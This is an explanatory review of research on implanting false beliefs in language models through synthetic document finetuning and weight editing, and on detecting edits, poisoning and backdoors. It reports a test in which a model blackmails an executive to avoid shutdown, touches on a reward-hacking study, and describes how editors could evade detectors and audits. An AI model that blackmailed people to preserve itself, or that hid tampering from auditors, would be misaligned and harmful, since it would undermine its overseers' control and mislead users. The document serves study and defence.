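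Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) introduced the term belief depth in *Believe It or Not* to describe how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They tested whether a model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally like a true one. They compared prompting, AlphaEdit and synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on 24 facts, usually implanting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

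| Type of falsehood | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 (they voted to keep them) |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

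The cake fact is one of the milder blatant falsehoods. Another is that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. The last group is the weakest evidence because the model had no training data that contradicted these claims and already treated many of them as plausible. The published list also includes the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, which did happen, so at least one entry seems to give the true version by mistake.

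### How the three methods implant a fact

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues used a multi-paragraph description of a world where that fact was true. In the description about cakes, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts meant to convince the model, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, which limits its weight changes to directions that hardly affect stored facts, the researchers split the description into single-sentence edits, one of which changed the best temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F.

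For SDF, a language model planned different types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then wrote and revised 40,000 of them. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama with LoRA to predict the text, much as in its original training. The documents contained no test questions, so Llama had to apply what it had read to answer questions and do tasks.

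Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had produced them. At one extreme, every text was a paraphrase of the same description. Variety hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but the model used the fact in related tasks much more often when the texts were varied. Paraphrases alone can thus teach a model to state a fact, but the model seems to need examples from many settings to apply it.

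### Use in related tasks

To test the cake fact, Slocum and colleagues had the model write code for a smart oven and a web page with a recipe. They asked it about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries without mentioning the fact. They also asked it to estimate roughly what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

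Prompting and SDF both did well on such questions, although blatant falsehoods were less successful in practical tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. For example, another implanted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. When a user asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, the prompted and SDF models recommended them and cited the supposed discovery, while the AlphaEdit model weighed the options without mentioning it.

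Some of this is still repetition. The SDF model's answer about finance students repeated an invented researcher, an invented hedge fund and its supposed 23% gain in accuracy from the original description. Mentioning a fact in a related setting is weaker evidence of belief than reasoning from it. The scoring also excludes ambiguous answers, so a model that mentions its implanted fact at every opportunity can score well.

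This task was harder than the one AlphaEdit was designed for. A short edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding more words makes the key for the subject less precise. The paper also describes the edit as changing the first matrix of an MLP layer, whereas AlphaEdit was designed to change the second. If that isn't just a wording error, it could have lowered the scores. Still, using more rewordings of each edit didn't consistently help, and AlphaEdit's portability was also very low in the earlier tests on ordinary fact triples.

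### Resistance to challenge

Prompting leaves the true fact in the weights, and a little pressure often brought it back into the model's answers. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model then answered that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, but the SDF model still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the implanted fact over four turns. The prompted model eventually called its story about Kansas "problematic", while the SDF model explained away each contradiction.

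SDF was less reliable at implanting blatant falsehoods, and whether a model seemed to believe one could depend on the question. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as the error.

More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts, including the cake fact, in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. In one response, the model noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes but chose 450°F. Across the six facts, it switched between the false and the true version in 10% of cases or fewer. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself after that. A model that can reason usefully for longer might find more contradictions.

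Evidence reduced belief in the implanted facts far more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts. But a search result supporting a falsehood similarly raised the unedited model's belief in it, which suggests that both models' answers mostly followed whatever text they had just been given. Belief in an implanted falsehood is therefore less likely to last in a chatbot that searches the web, provided the search finds accurate pages.

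### What the truth probes could separate

A model could act as if a claim were true while representing it internally as false. To look for this, Slocum and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. If h is the vector at the last token of a statement, the probe estimates the probability that the statement is true as

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

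They fitted the probe's w and b to 200 statements about general knowledge to learn a direction along which true and false statements differ. They then applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact, with either the true or the false answer filled in. The cake fact would pass if the probe rated 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

Facts implanted by prompting or SDF usually passed the probe test, except for the most blatantly false ones. This result is less impressive because prompted facts passed even though models easily gave them up when challenged. This kind of probe seems to detect what the model is treating as true at the moment, including claims in its prompt, but gives little evidence of how firmly the model will hold to them.

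In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues checked whether any single direction could separate the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. They included the implanted true facts to stop the probe from succeeding just by recognising synthetic training data.

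These probes identified most of the falsehoods, including blatant ones like the cake fact. They missed only the most plausible SDF facts, namely all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. But a probe that separates a fact from real knowledge doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. When the researchers broke one probe's direction down into more interpretable features, some concerned hypothetical scenarios or how normal something was. The generated documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, and the probe's results may have reflected this difference. A missed falsehood doesn't prove belief either, because a probe based on one direction in one layer can fail to detect other differences.

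### One model for any false fact

SDF requires a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with a single one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document in a marked slot in the system prompt. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in that slot as its own knowledge. They counted an answer as belief only if it was consistent with the fact and neither the answer nor the reasoning cited the prompt as the source.

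For facts outside the training set, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, then by about 0.1 with each tenfold increase in training facts, reaching 0.86 at 10,000. The test questions were simple, and the same language model wrote both the training facts and the test facts. After training on 4,000 facts, the rate was about 0.6 on facts from two public data sets, compared with 0.76 on the researchers' own facts.

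The beliefs were also easier to argue away than those from ordinary SDF. In one test, a user twice told the model that it was wrong, the second time claiming to have checked authoritative references. On a set of 80 facts, the prompt-conditioned model kept to the falsehood in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 55%, but this training penalised any mention of the prompt, so the model may partly have learned to hide where the fact came from.

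A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the false facts about 90% of the time but usually cited the prompt. Excluding the answers that cited the prompt, its belief rate was 20% or lower. Slocum and colleagues found no such decline with ordinary SDF, where larger models believed the facts at least as much as smaller ones did.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for hidden doubt with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate vectors into words. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". Just after the slot, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. The prompt-conditioned model averaged 0.01 for both. But training also lowered the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to roughly 0.3, so part of the change may be a general loss of scepticism. In the model without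 reinforcement learning, the count didn't predict which facts would survive a user's objections.

### Side effects of SDF

Implanting one falsehood can make a model more willing to accept others. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 newly invented ones, such as the "Ondari River", were real or fictional. For each name e, they calculated

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

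and subtracted the average for invented things from the average for real things. A difference of 1 would mean that the model told them apart perfectly.

| Model | Average p(e), real things | Average p(e), invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary SDF (25 models, one fact each) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

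The SDF models still recognised real things but were much more likely than before to accept invented names as real. They did better with famous fiction such as Hogwarts, for which the average was only 0.063. Confident documents about things that don't exist may have taught the models that an unfamiliar name is probably real. Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary web pages into their training data, which might reduce this damage. Sutradhar and Roger don't mention doing so for these 25 models.

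SDF can also make a model bring up the implanted fact when it isn't relevant. For example, Slocum and colleagues implanted the false fact that an ALS drug called Relyvrio had produced excellent trial results. When a user asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model worked the drug into the story. Mixing web pages into the training data and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. The overemphasis on the implanted fact also leaves traces in the model's activations, which auditors can use to detect the training.

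The opposite problem also occurs, where a model recalls an implanted fact when asked about it directly but doesn't act on it in a longer task. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that this happened often when using SDF at Apollo Research, a safety lab. For example, a model finetuned on documents stating that European regulators prefer defensive programming might ignore this when rewriting a particular piece of software. Some models also had trouble ending their answers and trailed off into gibberish. This happened in 2–10% of cases for gpt-oss-120b but almost never for Kimi K2.5. Scores on general benchmarks fell as well.

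### False facts with a protective purpose

Safety researchers have reasons to give models deep false beliefs. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, so an evaluator might want it to believe the scenario is real. Sutradhar and Roger also cite earlier uses of SDF to set up honeypots (situations designed to draw out misaligned behaviour) and to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible errors. Someone seeking help with a weapon would then get a confident wrong answer instead of a refusal they could try to get around. Shallow edits would be of little use here because the model could recover the truth as it reasoned.

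Sutradhar and Roger used their method to test whether a model would resort to blackmail more often if it believed a test scenario was real. In the scenario, an email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair. Their version of Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed him in 13 of 120 runs without an added fact and in 8 of 120 when the slot contained the statement that the deployment was real. This was a weak test of the idea, since the model identified the scenario as a test in only 5 of 120 runs without the added fact. Much of this model's apparent belief also consisted of openly following the prompt.

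Replacing dangerous knowledge with errors has a different weakness, because a model may abandon a planted error after reading an accurate document, as in the web-search experiment. The method may therefore work better for a model without access to outside sources, although a user could still paste in the correct information. The model would also give the errors to people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as students and doctors.

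Some critics object to the deception itself. Fine-tuning is one of the main ways developers instruct a model, and using it to plant lies could give future models reason to distrust what developers tell them. Defenders reply that a developer can tell the model that its training contains some false information without saying which claims are false. This disclosure might preserve trust on other subjects, but it would defeat the purpose of planting the false claims if it made the model suspicious of test scenarios.

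SDF doesn't have to involve falsehoods. Anthropic trains Claude on synthetic documents that reflect its constitution, a statement of the values Claude should have, and reports that this helps to reduce misaligned behaviour. Documents can also affect behaviour in unintended ways. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, but gave no examples of it. This training could make the behaviour more or less common. A false document about the model itself might therefore change what the model does as well as what it says.

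### Whether "belief" is the right word

Slocum and colleagues have some good evidence that SDF models are not just role-playing, or going along with a story while their knowledge of the truth stays intact. For comparison, they trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt called a fact false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model returned to the truth. SDF models kept to most falsehoods even when every training document began with a warning that it was synthetic and intended to make a model believe something false. The warnings noticeably weakened belief only in the blatant falsehoods. SDF models also held on to many false beliefs when acting on them would cause harm, whereas models that were only pretending tended to give them up.

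*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that beliefs implanted through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) remain open to doubts about role-play and context, and that checking whether a model holds one is essentially as hard as checking any other belief. For example, if a model uses the false inverse cube law of gravity in calculations but rejects it when proofreading, there is no single answer to what it believes about gravity.

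*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes language models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. This description seems to fit the evidence so far better. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar pattern for political opinions. The effect of training faded as questions moved further from the original topic, but the training still influenced some practical tasks. It is safer to specify which behaviour matters for a given purpose and test that. For example, someone spreading a false story needs the model to defend it in conversation, while an evaluator needs the model to act on it without prompting.

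### What depth costs

Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 per fact to generate 40,000 documents with Claude Haiku 3.5, and GPT-4.1 Nano would have cost about $16. They then had to train a 70-billion-parameter model on the documents and an equal number of web pages. Models typically came to believe plausible falsehoods after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and at the same rates 10,000 would cost $20 with Haiku or $4 with Nano. A prompt needs no training, and the fastest weight edits take a fraction of a second, but neither produced beliefs that held up across the tests.

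The documents and the training make this method resource-intensive, even though the change to the weights can be very small. Slocum and colleagues also implanted beliefs with rank-one LoRA updates, the same form of change that ROME makes to a single matrix. These updates worked well only after ten passes through the documents instead of one. A small edit can therefore implant a deep belief, but none of these studies found a way to compute such an edit directly from a single sentence.

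Prompt-conditioned SDF requires most of the work up front. Sutradhar and Roger trained their main model on almost 500,000 documents about 1,025 facts, about 12 times as many documents as Slocum and colleagues used in a single-fact run. After that, each new falsehood takes one sentence in the prompt. However, the editor needs control of the prompt as well as the weights, and a persistent user is more likely to persuade the model to abandon the falsehood.

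## Detecting that a model has been edited

Someone who downloads a model may want to know four different things about it:

- whether anyone has changed it since the developer released it
- whether the change affected a particular fact, such as what vaccines contain
- what new answer the editor put in
- whether the editor meant harm

Researchers who have a trustworthy copy of the original model can easily tell that a model has changed, and can often work out which fact was edited. Without that copy, they can still recover the new answer for some editing methods, but only if they already know a good deal about the edit. They can't tell from the weights alone whether the editor meant harm.

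### With a trusted copy of the original

The simplest check is a file hash, a short string of characters computed from the whole file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. If the developer publishes the hash of its release, users can compare it with the hash of their own copy. A match means, for all practical purposes, that the files are identical, but a mismatch can have many innocent causes, such as fine-tuning or storing the weights in a smaller number format. Users also need to know that an attacker hasn't altered the published hash, which a digital signature can help them verify.

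Subtracting the original weights from the suspect ones can help identify the editing method. If only one matrix differs, and every row of the difference is a multiple of the same row, the change looks like a ROME edit. MEMIT changes several neighbouring layers, and full fine-tuning changes almost all the weights.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, used the difference between a model's original and edited weights to recover the edited facts. They present the method as a privacy attack. If a company edits a model to erase someone's phone number, anyone with both versions of the weights could work out whose number it was. An examiner could use the same procedure to look for implanted falsehoods.

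The rank of the difference matrix (its number of independent rows) generally equals the number of facts edited in a batch. To find the subject, the examiner multiplies the difference by C, the matrix that summarises the stored keys. In ROME's formula, this cancels the inverse of C:

$$(W' - W)\,C = \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,k^{*T}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^T k^*}$$

Every row of the result is a multiple of k\*, the subject's key. In the two-dimensional example used earlier to explain ROME, this gives

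$$\begin{bmatrix}-1&1\\2&-2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}-1&0\\2&0\end{bmatrix}$$

and both rows are multiples of (1,0), the key of the edited subject. The examiner then computes the keys of many candidate subjects and measures how much of each key lies in the recovered direction. Here (1,0) would score 1, (1,1) would score 0.71 and (0,1) would score 0. Sun and colleagues adapted the procedure to MEMIT and AlphaEdit as well.

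The examiner recovers the relation by comparing how uncertain the two models are about the next word. An edit makes a model extremely confident after the edited prompt, so the examiner looks for the candidate prompt with the largest relative fall in uncertainty. Running that prompt on both models then gives the old and new answers. On Llama3-8B-Instruct with facts from CounterFact, Sun and colleagues identified over 99% of the subjects, and the prompts they recovered had a semantic similarity of 88% to the real ones.

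However, the examiner must know the editing method and its settings, and the candidate lists must include the right subject and relation. Sun and colleagues also designed a defence that adds decoys to the weight change, so that the recovered directions point to the wrong subjects. They meant it to protect erased private data, but someone hiding a falsehood could use it too.

This algebra doesn't apply to SDF, which changes the weights through ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the models' activations instead, meaning the internal vectors they compute as they process text. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' vectors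 in the middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here j is the token's position and N is the number of texts. To interpret the average difference, the researchers fed it into the model with a tool called Patchscope and recorded which words it made likely. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these words included "culinary". The researchers also added a magnified copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's vectors as the model wrote. This made the cake-baking model respond to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about a method for baking cakes.

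Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also ask both models five questions. They tested it on 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had implanted false facts. The agent named the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. But the agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on only 30% of the models. An examiner might therefore learn that someone had trained a model on cake baking without learning that the oven temperature was wrong.

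The traces also weaken when the editor mixes ordinary text into the training data. Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents clearly weakened them, and with equal numbers of each, the agents' average score was never above 2 out of 5. Slocum and colleagues used equal numbers in their SDF experiments, so an editor who follows their procedure may avoid most of these traces. Mixing in web pages also weakened the false belief, considerably in one of three small models and much less in the other two. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after broad training such as ordinary chat tuning, so the detection method works best for training on a narrow subject.

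All these comparisons depend on having the right reference. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, showed this with an audit meant to catch models altered to stop refusing harmful requests. The audit still worked after an honest mistake, such as comparing an altered chat model with the version from before chat training. But if the uploader named an already altered model as the original, the difference shrank and the suspect model passed. The difference was zero if the suspect model served as its own reference.

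### With a list of suspect facts

An examiner without the original model can still test whether particular facts have been edited. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues proposed a method in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024). They edited 1,000 facts in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with each of four methods, kept the edits that worked, and trained a classifier to tell edited facts from unedited ones. For each fact, they gave the model a reworded prompt and recorded the last token's final-layer hidden state and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. Edited answers tend to be unusually probable, which makes them easier to detect.

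They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged facts that were really edited) with recall R (the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A classifier trained on the unedited models scored about 46–50%. For edited models, scores were 91–98% for ROME, 74–89% for MEMIT, 54–81% for MEND, and 62–76% for MALMEN, a method related to MEND that makes many edits at once. On MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the classifier reached 85.4% with only 50 training facts and 87.2% with 300. When trained on the original versions of the two models, it worked about as well on their instruction-tuned versions. An examiner can therefore train the classifier on their own edits to a public model, without knowing any of the attacker's edits.

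But this classifier is less useful for finding falsehoods than one might expect from its scores, because someone who already suspects the model's answer about vaccines can check it against a reliable source. If the answer is wrong, the classifier adds evidence about whether someone tampered with the model by editing it after release or the error came from the training data.

Detection with these classifiers also depends on knowing the editing method. Mao and colleagues repeated the approach on GPT-2 XL in EditRisk-Bench and detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy. They could also detect in-context edits from the output probabilities alone. But each detector had to be trained on the editing method it was used for, so it performed poorly on unfamiliar ones.

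Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, tried to identify the kind of edit as well as detect it. Their classifiers sorted facts into six groups: misinformation, bias, offensive content, harmful advice, ordinary factual updates and no edit. The average F1 was 0.745 across four models and three editing methods, and the best classifier got 13.8% of cases wrong. Factual updates were the easiest to recognise and unedited facts the hardest, because the classifiers often labelled unedited facts as edited.

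These classifiers seem to have relied heavily on the topic of the question. The factual updates came from zsRE, while many of the harmful edits came from a collection of harmful text, so the wording of the two groups is very different. For Llama 3.1 edited by fine-tuning one layer, a classifier given only the text of the question and answer had an F1 of 0.77, and adding the token probabilities raised it to 0.86. Classifiers also did about as well where editing had often failed as where it had usually worked. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that failed edits leave traces too, but a question about tax fraud would look like part of a harmful edit even if the model's answer had not changed. If the classifiers were mostly relying on the topic, they would probably mistake a false claim written in the style of zsRE for an ordinary update.

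Li and colleagues are more optimistic than Mao and colleagues about detecting edits made with unfamiliar methods. When they trained a detector on edits from one method and tested it on edits from another, scores stayed above 60% of their usual level in 111 of 144 comparisons. That threshold is lenient, since an F1 of 0.8 could fall almost to 0.48 and still meet it. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and an attacker with a new method would have a fair chance of escaping either detector.

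Users of a hosted model have even less information, since they can't inspect its hidden states. Li and colleagues simulated this case using only the text and probabilities from open-weight models. At the time, the OpenAI and DeepSeek interfaces returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but Claude's returned none.

### With the edited weights alone

EditScope, which Youssef and colleagues introduced in their paper on tracing and reversing edits, doesn't need a list of suspect facts. It tries to name the new object, o′, from the edited matrix alone. It works as follows:

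1. The examiner makes several hundred practice edits, each on a fresh copy of the model, and saves every edited matrix with its new object.
2. Five invented tokens replace the usual question. Their vectors are random and never change.
3. The examiner puts one saved matrix into the model, runs the model on the five tokens, and compares the prediction with the object from that edit.
4. Training adjusts the other weights in one layer to make the right object more likely, then repeats this with the remaining matrices.
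5. Finally, the examiner inserts the suspect matrix and reads off the model's most likely answer.

For the i-th practice edit, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log P_{W'_i}\left[o'_i \mid x_{\text{fixed}}\right]$$

where $W'_i$ is the edited matrix, $o'_i$ is its new object and $x_{\text{fixed}}$ stands for the five tokens. The tokens are the same every time, so only the matrix can tell the model which answer to give.

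Youssef and colleagues trained EditScope on 600 matrices from 20 relations. They tested it on 300 other matrices from those relations and 330 from 11 relations not in the training set. The table shows the percentage of matrices for which it identified the right object.

| Editing method | Model | Relations seen in training | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
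| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

EditScope works so well on ROME because ROME makes the new answer far more probable than it needs to be, which strongly alters the matrix. AlphaEdit changes the matrix much less, and EditScope almost never identified its edits. An attacker could therefore evade EditScope by using AlphaEdit, which is just as easy to obtain. MEND's edits were among the easier ones for EditScope to detect, although they were among the hardest for the classifiers. Using EditScope and the classifiers together would therefore cover more editing methods than using either alone.

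These accuracy figures also assume that the examiner knows the editing method, which is necessary for making suitable practice edits. Each test matrix contained only one edit, and the practice matrices came from the clean model. An examiner with only the edited weights would have to make the practice edits on top of the suspect one, and the figures don't cover that case. An examiner with the clean matrix could use the subtraction method, which also works on AlphaEdit.

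The examiner must also know which matrix to look at, and in the GPT models this is easy to work out. More than 80% of the rows in a ROME update point in the same direction, so the update makes the rows of the edited matrix much more alike. In one set of edits to GPT-2 XL, the average similarity between rows rose more than 175-fold, far above the level in any unedited layer. In Llama 3, about half of the update's rows point in one direction and the rest in the opposite direction, and the similarity hardly changes.

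Youssef and colleagues therefore tried another test. They split a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces and removed between 0 and 15 of the largest. Each time, they had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages, and they then counted the different continuations for each passage. GPT-J averaged 1.37 continuations with the original matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84, a small gap for someone who has to check dozens of layers in a suspect model. Youssef and colleagues also remove these pieces to reverse edits. Holmov and colleagues may offer a better starting point for detection, since they found that different ROME and MEMIT edits depend on a shared subset of weights.

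Even when EditScope works, it gives only part of the fact. "Microchips" would be a strong hint, but "Paris" could belong to thousands of edits. A separate classifier can predict the relation from the edited matrix. With two possible relations, it was right 92–99% of the time. With 30, it was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 57% for GPT-J and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing. Neither method identifies the subject, so the examiner still has to search for it by asking the model questions.

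### Language models that read weights

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, November 2026) tested whether a general-purpose model could audit another model just by reading its weights. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text. Astra could read and write files but not run code. The researchers told it that one of the models was poisoned, meaning that its training data contained examples that taught it to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared.

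Astra picked the right model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they were added in extra training at the end. Random guessing would get 7 or more right about 17% of the time, and Goworek and colleagues don't count the second result as good evidence of skill. The model poisoned at the end was the clean model with small changes spread over all its weights, while the model poisoned throughout was trained separately from the start and differed much more from the clean one.

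Astra never found the keyword or described what the poisoned models did. In the ten successful runs, it noticed that some rare tokens had trained vectors in one model but looked untrained in the other, and took them to be the trigger. These vectors were probably trained because the tokens appeared in the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned at the end, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained it to stop writing early.

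A harder task used adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. Astra had to choose between a harmless adapter and one that made the model lie or run a scam. It was right in 23 of 32 cases, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time if the cases were independent, but they reused the same four adapters, so the evidence is weaker. When the malicious adapter had a hidden trigger, Astra did no better than chance.

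The models were small, with 190 million parameters in the poisoning test and 0.8 billion in the adapter test. Goworek and colleagues did the work in three days and tested changes in behaviour rather than edited facts. A single ROME edit affects far fewer weights than extra training, so it would probably be harder to spot by reading the weights. But an auditor would normally let the model run code, and Astra could then subtract one set of weights from the other, which would work much better than reading them.

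In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about another network's weights, such as whether the network has dead neurons. Their oracle, based on a model with 3 billion parameters, takes the weights as input and doesn't need the original network for comparison. They trained it on about 4,400 tiny networks with deliberate but harmless defects, then tested it on networks with backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger), which were absent from its training set.

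AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The oracle's AUROC was 0.93 on one standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds, including some designed to evade detection. In the mixed test, a simple statistical detector scored 0.93 on the standard kind, against the oracle's 0.89, but only 0.45 on a fainter version, where the oracle scored 0.77. For an examiner who doesn't know the method of attack, the oracle's consistency matters more than the best score on one kind.

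However, the networks had only about 2,000 parameters. Kabra and colleagues say that feeding in full weight matrices becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters, and most editing studies use models about a thousand times larger than that.

General-purpose models that read weights can also rely too heavily on prior knowledge. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) found that one such model, working without tools or special training, did local arithmetic on the weights well but described what a network was for largely from what it had already learned about public data sets. Similarly, Goworek and colleagues found that when Astra examined networks that played newly invented games, it reconstructed the layout of the board but often named a familiar game. An auditor that makes this mistake might report a plausible edit that nobody made.

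### What a flag means when tampering is rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a website hosts 1,000 models and someone has tampered with five of them. A test catches 95% of the tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It will flag 4.75 tampered models on average (95% of 5) and 49.75 clean ones (5% of 995). The probability that a flagged model is tampered with is therefore

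$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{4.75}{4.75 + 49.75} \approx 0.09$$

so about 91% of the flags are false alarms. Nobody knows the real rate of tampering, and five in 1,000 is only an assumption. The published tests of whole models have higher false-alarm rates than this imaginary one. The table applies their results to the same 1,000 models, although one test looks for missing refusals and the other for backdoors in tiny networks.

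| Test | Tampered models caught | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary test | 95% | 5% | 8.7% |
| Hurtado, unfamiliar model families | 90% | 11% | 3.9% |
| Kabra and colleagues, standard backdoor | 94% | 20% | 2.3% |

For half of its flags to be correct, the imaginary test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. A second, equally accurate test would also help. If its errors were independent of the first test's, about 64% of the models flagged by both would have been tampered with. But two tests that respond to the same feature of the weights will tend to flag the same clean models. In theory, a clean result from the first test is more informative. It lowers the chance of tampering from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 3,800, provided that the attacker hasn't designed the change to avoid the test.

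The problem is worse for tests of individual facts. The classifier from *Has this Fact been Edited?* did best on ROME edits to GPT-J, with a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 97.4%. If half of the test facts were edited, as the scores suggest, it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. An examiner using it to find one edited fact among 10,000 would have to check about 140 false alarms.

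A file hash can show that a model file has changed with practically no false alarms, but this is easier than detecting a knowledge edit. On a site full of fine-tuned models, nearly every file differs from some developer's original, and almost all of those changes are harmless. A flag is therefore most useful for choosing which models to examine more closely. Hurtado likewise recommends that a flag lead to review rather than rejection.

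### Why weights cannot reveal intent

A false edit made by honest mistake and one made to deceive people can produce identical weights, in which case no test of the weights could distinguish them. For example, someone who believes a mistaken news report and someone who wants to deceive people could make the same edit to the same model, with the same method and settings, and produce files that are identical in every bit.

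True and false edits change the weights in the same kind of way, so an examiner can't tell from the weights alone whether an edit is a correction. The examiner has to recover the new answer and check whether it is true.

Hurtado's audit shows how this limits a practical test. Its weight signal measures how concentrated a change is:

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The σ's are the singular values of the difference between the original and suspect matrices, largest first, and the audit averages the result over a set of layers. Any rank-one change to a single matrix scores 1, whatever its purpose. The signal therefore responds to some harmless edits that are also low-rank (concentrated in a few directions), and it can't distinguish removing a model's refusals from strengthening them.

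To make the audit more specific, Hurtado added a signal based on activations, which measures how differently the suspect model represents harmful and harmless requests compared with the original. On 57 models without refusals and 37 harmless variants, the weight signal alone had an AUROC of 0.90, the activation signal alone 0.84, and the two together 0.95. Hurtado also trained a model that passed both tests while still complying with harmful requests.

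The activation signal works because refusal is a general behaviour that leaves a measurable pattern. False facts leave no equally reliable pattern. The nearest equivalent is a truth probe, but the probes Slocum and colleagues used missed the most plausible falsehoods. Even a perfect measure of refusal wouldn't show why someone had removed it, since a safety researcher and a criminal might both do so.

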